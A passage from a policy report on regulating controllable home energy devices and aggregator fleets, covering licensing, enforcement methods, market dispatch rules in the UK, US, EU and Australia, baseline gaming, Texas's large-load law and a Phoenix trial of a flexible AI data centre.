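Licensees will also have to carry out a "load control check", which means considering foreseeable harm from their commands and relying on trusted data. The check could catch a false price before it reaches a fleet. Some companies objected that the draft wording was too vague and that they can't see conditions on the local network. The government replied that it expects only reasonable steps, and it promised guidance.

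The plan does not yet set a response time. Licensees must join the industry codes that govern the grid, but the bodies that run the codes will decide later what to require of them. A company could hold a licence in 2028 without having promised that its fleet will respond within 15 or even 60 minutes.

The cybersecurity rules are more developed and depend on size. A company that controls 300 MW, equivalent to 60,000 batteries at 5 kW, faces rules similar to those for other essential services. DESNZ's *Large load controllers tier 1 cyber assessment framework and associated guidance* proposes a separate set of standards for these companies because they rely more on connected computers than traditional energy companies do. Smaller licensees get 18 months to meet a lighter standard, so those licensed at the start have until September 2029.

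A company may hold a licence without having been examined, because the law will treat a licence as granted if Ofgem can't decide the application during the transition period. This protects businesses from the regulator's delays, but Ofgem should then examine the largest fleets first. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* also says Ofgem will waive some conditions for electricity suppliers whose existing licences already protect customers.

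### Eight ways to enforce performance

A government or network operator can combine several methods, and a company could satisfy each of them on paper without improving its response:

| Method | Who can use it | On whom | How to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of sale | Government, or a network operator through its connection rules | Manufacturers of new devices | Pass the product test, then run the service on too small a server |
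| Licence | Government and regulator | Aggregators, and manufacturers if the law covers them | Move control to an exempt affiliate |
| Service contract | Network operator, retailer or aggregator | The company that runs the platform | Meet a yearly uptime target but fail during mass orders |
| Excluding a failing fleet | Whoever calculates the available megawatts | Manufacturers and aggregators | Prepare specially for the small tests that lead to readmission |
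| Independent audit | Regulator, or a customer with a contract | Any platform | Show the auditor good procedures and a test server |
| Direct device control | Network operator through its connection rules | Manufacturers of new devices | Pass the first test, then break the feature with an update |
| Escrow of code or credentials | Regulator, or a customer with a contract | The company that runs the platform | Deposit old code without the keys needed to use it |
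| Fine | Regulator or court | Companies with duties under the law | Report when the server accepted an order, not when power changed |

Uptime is an especially poor target for a contract. A server that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could all fall on the day the operator needs it. A server can also be running while a queue delays its commands for hours. A better contract would require, for example, that 90 per cent of connected devices change their output within 15 minutes of an order to the whole fleet, as confirmed by meter readings.

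Synergy combines two of these methods. It excludes a faulty manufacturer's fleet, which makes the operator's estimate more reliable but doesn't penalize the manufacturer. AEMO notes that Synergy also has contracts that set service standards for some manufacturers, as part of the process for listing their products on its website. Manufacturers that want to sell there have some reason to care about the listing. The contracts give Synergy an agreement to enforce, but they don't guarantee good results, as the disappointing drill of March 2025 showed.

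Large manufacturers are harder to discipline. If one company provides 40 per cent of a 200 MW response, excluding its fleet leaves the operator 80 MW short. Banning its existing devices would also punish households that did nothing wrong. A regulator should probably stop new sales first, as South Australia's traffic-light system does with solar retailers whose installations fail their tests. Some of those AEMO consulted thought international trade law might apply, so the regulator would need to hold domestic and foreign companies to the same standard.

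A fine works only if the company expects to pay it. Suppose faster servers cost A$1 million a year and the fine for a slow response is A$3 million. If the only check is a real emergency once every five years, the expected fine is A$0.6 million a year, so staying slow is cheaper. A compulsory annual drill raises the expected fine to at least A$3 million a year. If the company has no assets in the country, the regulator could require a deposit or make the importer liable.

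Aggregators are usually easier to hold accountable than manufacturers because they earn money from the fleet every month, and a customer can withhold that money. Aggregators that sell into a wholesale market may also face penalties if they fail to deliver.

### When a platform closes

None of these methods helps much once the company has left the market. In October 2024, Enel X Way closed its North American charging business. It said its JuiceBox home chargers would still charge cars but would lose their online functions. A network operator that relied on the platform to stop those chargers would have lost control of them while they kept drawing power.

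Solar systems should at least drop to their fallback limits. An owner with a 1.5 kW limit might then lose export income for years because of a closure that had nothing to do with them. Expired security certificates could do the same to a whole fleet in one day, even if the manufacturer is still in business.

Source-code escrow offers partial protection. The manufacturer deposits its software with an independent company, which releases it if the platform closes. But a successor also needs the cloud configuration, the customer records and the digital keys that authenticate a new server to the devices. Without those keys, the inverters will probably reject the new server's commands.

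Holding the keys in escrow creates a new risk because anyone who steals them could take over the fleet. The escrow company can divide a key among five organisations so that any three, but no fewer, can reconstruct it. To test whether the deposit is complete, the regulator should also require a yearly rehearsal in which another company builds the platform from the deposited material and takes control of perhaps 100 volunteers' devices.

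A simpler method is available for new devices. If the inverter itself supports CSIP-AUS and can accept a new server address from an authorised party, the network operator can move the inverter to the operator's own server when the manufacturer's server closes. The backstop would keep working without rebuilding the old platform. Someone would still have to supply security updates, so a manufacturer that leaves the market should have to hand over its update keys or pay another company to maintain the firmware for the rest of the devices' expected life.

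## Keep operator control when devices trade in markets

A well-built, tested and licensed fleet of home batteries can still be unavailable to the operator because its owner has sold the energy to someone else. Most of these devices earn money by trading, and the operator often needs them when their energy is worth most. The operator therefore has to know which messages a trading company may ignore.

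### Prices, bids, instructions and orders

| Signal | Who may refuse | What refusal costs | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price signal | Anyone | The income or saving missed | Only the change in total demand |
| Accepted bid | The seller, by changing its bid in time or buying its way out | The market price of replacing the energy | The promised amount and price |
| Dispatch instruction | Nobody who has joined the scheme, except for safety or physical reasons | Loss of market rights, or a penalty from the regulator | The target and the fleet's measured output |
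| Emergency order | Nobody the law or a contract binds, except for safety or physical reasons | A legal penalty or disconnection | Whatever the fleet's meters report |

In eastern Australia, an accepted bid becomes a dispatch instruction within five minutes. In the day-ahead markets of Europe and the United States, acceptance and dispatch can be most of a day apart, and a seller who fails to deliver normally pays for replacement energy at the later price.

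Price signals alone can be very useful. At 6 pm on 27 January 2026, Victoria's demand passed a 17-year-old record by nearly 200 MW. In a speech at Australian Energy Week, the chief executive of AEMO (2026) called households with new home batteries the most remarkable part of the day, and said most of these batteries were not in centrally controlled virtual power plants. They helped because their owners' software was avoiding expensive power.

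### When ignoring an instruction pays

Suppose an aggregator's batteries can deliver 1 MW and hold 1 MWh. It offers to discharge them between six and seven for A$300 a MWh, and the system operator accepts. Just before six, the forecast price for the following hour jumps to A$2,000. The penalty for not delivering is A$500, so the aggregator compares:

follow the instruction: A$300

ignore it and sell an hour later: 2,000 − 500 = A$1,500

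Ignoring the instruction earns A$1,200 more. The penalty has to exceed A$1,700 (A$2,000 − A$300) to make following the instruction more profitable. If the operator notices only half of all failures, the penalty has to exceed A$3,400.

A fixed penalty would have to be very large to cover every case, because the gain from waiting is A$19,700 at a price of A$20,000 a MWh. If genuine faults prevent the fleet from delivering on one in every 20 instructions, a penalty of A$19,700 costs it an average of A$985 per instruction, more than three times what it earns for delivering. A careful company would leave a voluntary scheme with those terms.

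It's better to link the penalty to the gain. The regulator could take back whatever the withheld energy earned above A$300, plus a fifth of that amount. In the example this comes to A$2,040, which is enough to deter the aggregator. A fleet that failed because its server broke, and sold nothing later, would owe little. The regulator would need meter readings from both the hour of the instruction and the later hour.

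Companies also need a legitimate way to revise their bids. Australian rules allow a bidder to submit a new bid when conditions change, as long as it isn't false or misleading. The operator then knows that the power won't be available and can schedule a replacement. In ordinary trading, penalties mainly have to make failing to notify the operator more expensive than submitting a new bid. In an emergency, the operator needs an order that a new bid can't cancel, because a fine can't supply the missing power when it is needed.

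### Three claims on the same batteries

Now suppose that the fleet consists of 200 batteries of 5 kW each, on streets where the network can accept only 3 kW from each home. The system operator is short of supply and wants the full 1 MW. The aggregator has already sold 0.4 MW for the same hour to a retailer, and the demand forecast includes that sale. Ignoring the households' own use:

the most the network can carry: 200 × 3 kW = 0.6 MW

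new supply for the operator: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 MW

The operator asked for 1 MW but gains only 0.2 MW. The retailer loses nothing, since the batteries discharge in the hour it paid for. If the retailer had bought the energy for eight o'clock, an emergency order at six would use up that energy, and the aggregator would have to buy a replacement. The aggregator's contract should specify who pays for it.

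### The United States: the local utility prevails, and the aggregator pays

Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Order 2222, which opened wholesale markets to aggregators, also requires each market operator to let a distribution utility override a dispatch instruction when necessary to protect the local network's safety or reliability. The market operator needs this help because it can't see the local network, as the US Energy Department's Electricity Advisory Committee pointed out in *FERC Order 2222 Recommendations* (2021).

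In the example, the utility could therefore hold the fleet to 0.6 MW. The aggregator would still face any existing penalty for the missing 0.4 MW, because Order 2222 applies non-performance penalties even when the utility's override caused the failure. This rule gives aggregators a strong reason to learn about local limits before they bid, but it is harsh on them when a line fails without warning.

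A utility could also misuse the override, for example to favour its own programme over a competitor's. The coordination process that Patel (2026) describes guards against this by requiring utilities to document the reason for each override. Utilities can also object when an aggregator enrols customers. But according to NRECA's *FERC 2222 Operational Technical and Business Perspectives*, written for electricity cooperatives, utilities can't broadly prohibit aggregators from operating.

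The order has two large exceptions. Customers of utilities that distributed 4 million MWh or less in the previous year cannot take part unless the local regulator allows it, according to the public power association APPA. State regulators can also bar demand response, in which customers are paid to use less electricity.

Implementation has been slow. New York's system operator opened its market to mixed fleets of small devices in 2024. That July, FERC (2024) accepted most of the plan from PJM, the system operator for much of the eastern United States, but required another filing. PJM later obtained a delay until February 2028 for its energy and reserve markets. Patel's slides from March 2026 still list the cost of utilities' telemetry among the gaps. So far, the evidence on how the American override rule works with large fleets is less clear than the rule itself.

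### Europe: limits before activation

The European Union's 2017 regulation on system operation sets a similar order of priority. When a fleet applies to provide reserves, the distribution network operator can limit or exclude it for technical reasons. The distribution operator can also set temporary limits later, but only before the transmission system operator activates the reserve, and under procedures the two have agreed. In the example, the distribution operator would have to announce the 3 kW limit before six o'clock, and the transmission operator would then know to count on 0.6 MW.

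The EU's 2019 electricity law lets a household sign up with an independent aggregator without its supplier's consent. It also requires network operators that order a change in output or consumption outside a market to compensate the owner, unless the owner accepted a connection without guaranteed access. The compensation rule applies directly in every member state, but the rule on aggregators depends on national law. France has let independent aggregators sell demand reductions in its wholesale market for more than a decade, while some other countries took years to write the necessary rules.

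A dedicated EU code on demand response is meant to reduce these differences. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, sent a draft to the European Commission in March 2025. The draft covers how fleets qualify, how to measure their response, and how the two kinds of network operator should coordinate. It is not binding until the Commission adopts it, so the older laws and national rules still apply to any conflict.

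Australia has left the question of blame more open. AEMC's *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024) makes aggregators responsible for keeping their bids within any local export limits. Network companies must consult aggregators about how the limits work but don't have to give a fixed period of notice. The retailer AGL (2025) objected that aggregators shouldn't be blamed when they could not reasonably have foreseen a change. AEMC replied that the energy regulator can use its discretion.

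AGL has a good point, and a deadline for announcing limits would settle most cases. If the network announces a limit at least 30 minutes ahead, the aggregator has time to change its bid and should pay a penalty if it doesn't. If the network gives less notice, the aggregator should lose the payment for energy it didn't deliver but owe no penalty. AEMC encouraged 30 minutes' notice in its draft.

### What an Australian fleet gains by becoming visible

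AEMC's 2024 decision creates "voluntarily scheduled resources", which are fleets of devices that bid in the wholesale market and follow instructions as a power station does. Only the company that settles a customer's electricity with the market, usually the retailer, can enrol that customer's devices. *Voluntary Scheduled Resources*, by the vendor GridBeyond, gives the minimum size as 1 MW.

AEMC's worked example is an invented retailer, Ralph Energy, that controls batteries in 1,200 homes, with a combined 12 MW and 15.5 MWh. It keeps 2 MW back to cover unexpected changes in the households' consumption, which is normally 2 MW:

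| Market price per MWh | Batteries | Bid for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Below A$0 | Charge at 10 MW | Consume 12 MW |
| A$0 to A$300 | Do nothing | Consume 2 MW |
| Above A$300 | Discharge at 10 MW | Supply 8 MW |

AEMO would see a fleet that supplies 8 MW, a third less than the batteries' rated power, and would also learn how much energy the batteries hold. Full batteries last 93 minutes at 10 MW, and Ralph has to change its bid before they run out.

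The fleet gets one target every five minutes. Individual homes don't have to do anything in particular, as long as the fleet's total meets the target. The company must also send live measurements and a seven-day availability forecast, and have someone ready to act on instructions.

In return, the fleet can set the market price and sell regulation, the service that continuously corrects small frequency errors. It doesn't have to share the cost of AEMO's emergency reserves and directions. AEMO can also pay early participants through tenders, up to A$50 million in total, or about A$1 a year for each customer on the eastern grid.

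Consumers gain too. Modelling for AEMC put the net benefit at A$800 million by 2050, or A$489 million if few fleets join. About half of the gross benefit comes from AEMO making smaller forecasting errors, which would let it buy less frequency reserve. These figures exclude participants' costs.

### The fleet can switch its obligations off

The main weakness for the operator is that a company can withdraw its fleet. It can "deactivate" the fleet for as long as it likes, during which it must keep sending bids and data but doesn't have to follow energy instructions. Or it can "hibernate" the fleet for between 30 days and 18 months and send nothing.

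AEMO can direct an active fleet in an emergency but not one that is deactivated or hibernating. AEMC notes that companies worried about being directed can deactivate or hibernate their fleets. AEMO can still use its separate power to instruct any registered participant, including the retailer, whatever the fleet's status. But a company that deactivates its fleet at five o'clock, before a shortage expected at six, makes the fleet harder for AEMO to use.

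AEMC chose this flexibility deliberately. The retailer Red Energy and the Australian Energy Council warned that easier terms for small fleets could threaten security and move costs onto consumers. AEMC replied that early fleets will be too small to matter much, and that strict terms would keep them out of the scheme, where AEMO can't see them at all. That argument is convincing for a 10 MW fleet but much less so for a 150 MW one, and AEMC's rules let AEMO set different requirements for the two. AEMO should require large fleets to give notice before they deactivate.

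AEMC's *Small changes to Integrating Price-Responsive Resources rule* (2026) lets AEMO direct a fleet that keeps missing its targets to follow, as far as practicable, a schedule that AEMO sets. Under the original version of the rules, AEMO could only cap the fleet's output or consumption, which doesn't help when the fleet is supplying too little.

None of this has started yet. AEMO's *Voluntarily scheduled resources guidelines consultation* (2025) produced final guidelines on 27 November 2025, and the rules set 23 May 2027 as the first day of dispatch. In August 2026, however, AEMO asked AEMC in its *IPRR staged implementation approach* (2026) to let it introduce the scheme in stages, so some parts may start on a different date.

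Most home devices will probably not take part. AEMC expects the first entrants to be groups of medium-sized batteries, such as several of 4.9 MW each, and thinks most price-responsive devices will stay out. In a later submission, AGL (2025) said it was still uncertain whether mixed fleets of home batteries from several manufacturers could supply the live data AEMO wants. AEMO will see the fleets that stay out only as errors in its demand forecast, which it now has to report on every year.

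### Paying for a reduction that never happened

The Australian scheme pays participating fleets for the power that crosses their meters, so no one has to estimate what they would have done otherwise. Many other programmes pay for reductions below such an estimate, called a baseline, which a company can inflate.

Suppose a fleet normally draws 1 MW at six in the evening, and its baseline is its average over the last ten days. On five of those days, the aggregator charges the batteries at six, which adds 0.5 MW. The baseline rises to 1.25 MW. During the event the fleet draws 0.6 MW:

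real reduction: 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 MW

measured reduction: 1.25 − 0.6 = 0.65 MW

At A$1,000 per MWh, a one-hour event pays A$650 instead of A$400. The operator is also worse off at the next event, because it expects 0.65 MW and gets 0.4 MW.

FERC's investigators found something similar at Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine that normally ran its own generator. The company turned the generator down while the market operator was measuring the mill's usual consumption, so that running it later looked like a reduction in consumption. The company agreed in 2013 to a US$10 million penalty. Software can do the same with batteries in thousands of homes, without anyone visiting them.

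Comparing the fleet with randomly chosen homes that don't take part, as in a drill, makes this much harder. The aggregator mustn't know in advance which homes are in the comparison group, or it could inflate their consumption too. A separate meter on the battery also helps, because it keeps the household's cooking and heating out of the calculation, but the operator still can't tell from it why the battery charged at six.

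### One response, two buyers

An aggregator might sell the same 1 MW to the system operator as reserve and to the local network as relief for a transformer. Two payments may be fair if a single discharge of the batteries meets both needs. But supply can fall short when each buyer plans as if it controlled the batteries. Suppose an operator needs 200 MW and counts on 150 MW from power stations and 50 MW from batteries, but a retailer has already used the same 50 MW to lower its own demand forecast. Supply is then 50 MW short, even though every contract looks valid.

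Order 2222 allows market operators to restrict double payment for the same service, and FERC examined New York's rules on this in 2022. State regulators can write rules too, as Greentech Media's *‘Game-Changer’ FERC Order Opens Up Wholesale Grid Markets to Distributed Energy Resources* reported when FERC adopted the order. Any such rule needs a shared register that lists each device once and records who has a claim on it in each hour, because otherwise two buyers paying for the same service from one device can't discover each other.

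Customers who opt out on the day cause a similar but smaller gap. If 1,000 homes with 5 kW batteries enrol, the aggregator appears to have 5 MW. As a hypothetical example, 5 per cent of owners might override it on an ordinary evening and 20 per cent during a heatwave, when they fear a blackout and want to keep their batteries full. The aggregator should then promise 4 MW, because the operator will call on it during the heatwave.

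### When low prices have already switched the fleet off

Negative prices had often shut down South Australia's large solar sites before an emergency order arrived. If a region has 100 MW of such sites and low prices have already stopped 60 MW, an order to curtail all of them adds only 40 MW to operational demand.

The order should still go to all 100 MW. Curtailing other solar systems removes cheap supply, which can raise the price above zero, and the 60 MW might then come back on. If it did, the order would lower operational demand by 20 MW on net. Holding those sites off doesn't add to the response, but it keeps the existing 60 MW reduction in place until the emergency ends. A control-room display should therefore show the two amounts separately, as 40 MW available and 60 MW to hold.

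Batteries have the opposite problem. If very low prices have already led them to charge at full power, an operator's order to charge has no effect, and they may be full within the hour.

### Should owners be paid, or compelled?

One argument for compulsion is that few people volunteer. Hannam (2026), in *Home battery owners need more flexibility to break resistance to VPPs*, reports that few Australian battery owners have joined a virtual power plant, and that a survey by Rewiring Australia found concerns about losing control and a lack of trust. Glandt, who works for a company that sells these programmes to American utilities, puts enrolment there at around 10 per cent, although roughly 80 per cent of customers say they want help managing their energy (*No home left behind*, 2026). If every home exports solar power at noon and only one in ten will accept a limit, the volunteers can't protect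 the system alone, and everyone else gets the benefit of a stable grid without contributing.

An export limit that is rarely applied also costs the owner little. South Australia's drill cost the average household less than a dollar, and administering a payment to compensate for that loss could cost more than the loss itself.

Paying owners has advantages, though. An operator who has to pay will look for cheaper options before using the backstop, and owners who earn money from the connection have a reason to fix their Wi-Fi. Payment can also compensate owners when an order takes something that clearly belongs to them. If an order empties 8 kWh from a battery and the household buys it back at 40 cents a kWh, the household loses A$3.20 and some battery life, and has no reserve if its street loses power that night.

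A sensible approach is to make export limits compulsory but pay households for the use of their stored energy or for a loss of comfort. A household connects to a shared network, so limiting what it sends there is a reasonable condition of connection, provided that the rules restrict the limits to emergencies and the operator publishes each use. Discharging a battery or switching off an air conditioner goes further and should normally need a contract. The contract should state how many times a year the company may act, how much energy it must leave in the battery, and how the household can quit.

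If the operator still has to compel a discharge to prevent a blackout, it should compensate the owner afterwards. Australia takes roughly this approach to scheduled fleets. Companies may receive compensation when AEMO directs them. AEMC also decided that AEMO could not make a fleet run at a loss just to relieve a congested line, partly because households may own the batteries.

Payment by the kilowatt-hour can be unfair to people at the far end of a weak line, who face stricter limits. Rhodes and Mathieu consider paying members of a fleet by the size of their equipment instead, regardless of how much they can export. That treats neighbours more evenly, but an owner whose device is rarely usable earns as much as one whose device is used often, so an aggregator would also need to pay owners for responding.

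### Texas makes large sites controllable before they connect

A data centre avoids many of these difficulties. A site that draws 75 MW can provide as much relief as 15,000 home batteries discharging at 5 kW. It has one owner, a few large meters, and staff the utility can phone. The utility can also refuse to connect it until the controls work.

Texas adopted this approach in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It covers sites of 75 MW or more, and the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. If such a site connects after 31 December 2025, the utility must be able to curtail it when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders power cuts, and any equipment needed for this must be installed before the site connects. Certain critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt. In an emergency, ERCOT may also require large sites with substantial backup generation to switch to it or reduce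 their demand, after reasonable notice.

The law adds a voluntary, paid service for large sites that agree to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Sites that already cut their consumption when prices are high, or that sell another reliability service, can't take part. This exclusion addresses the double payment described above, since ERCOT would otherwise pay for reductions that were going to happen anyway.

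The compulsory rule doesn't cover data centres that connected before 2026, and the commission has to write much of the detail. If a utility cut off a site, the sudden loss of several hundred megawatts of demand would disturb the grid's frequency. It is much better if the owner can reduce demand gradually, and a trial in Arizona tested whether an AI data centre could do this.

### The Phoenix trial

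*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun, Megrue and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The company Emerald AI ran its software on a cluster of 256 AI processors in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, working with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, Salt River Project. The cluster ran a mix of jobs typical of AI work, including training models and answering batches of queries.

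The researchers first sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some jobs could not slow down, while others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 per cent of their average speed over a few hours. When the utility needed the cluster to use less power, the software chose which jobs to slow or pause and which processors to run at lower power. If a fifth of the cluster's power goes to jobs that can't slow down, the other jobs have to cut theirs by about 31 per cent to reduce the total by a quarter.

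On 3 May 2025, a hot day with high demand for air conditioning, the cluster cut its power use by 25 per cent over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. It then returned to normal without exceeding its original consumption, so it avoided the rebound that water heaters can cause. The jobs stayed within their agreed limits on delay. The software needed no batteries or hardware changes.

The result is good evidence that flexible computing can meet a 15-minute target, but the trial was small. If each processor and its share of the server drew 1 kW, the cluster used about 256 kW and the reduction was about 64 kW, as much as 13 home batteries could supply. Emerald AI sells the software, and the researchers chose a mix of jobs with plenty of flexibility. A data centre that mostly processes customers' queries as they arrive might have much less flexibility, particularly at six in the evening.

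A large site could combine the two methods. A 75 MW site would first cut its load by 25 per cent, which would provide 18.75 MW within 15 minutes while most of the computing continued. If the operator needed more, the site could move the other 56.25 MW to its backup generators in stages, and the utility would disconnect the site only if the owner failed to act. The connection agreement can set a deadline for each step, and one meter would show whether the owner had met each deadline.
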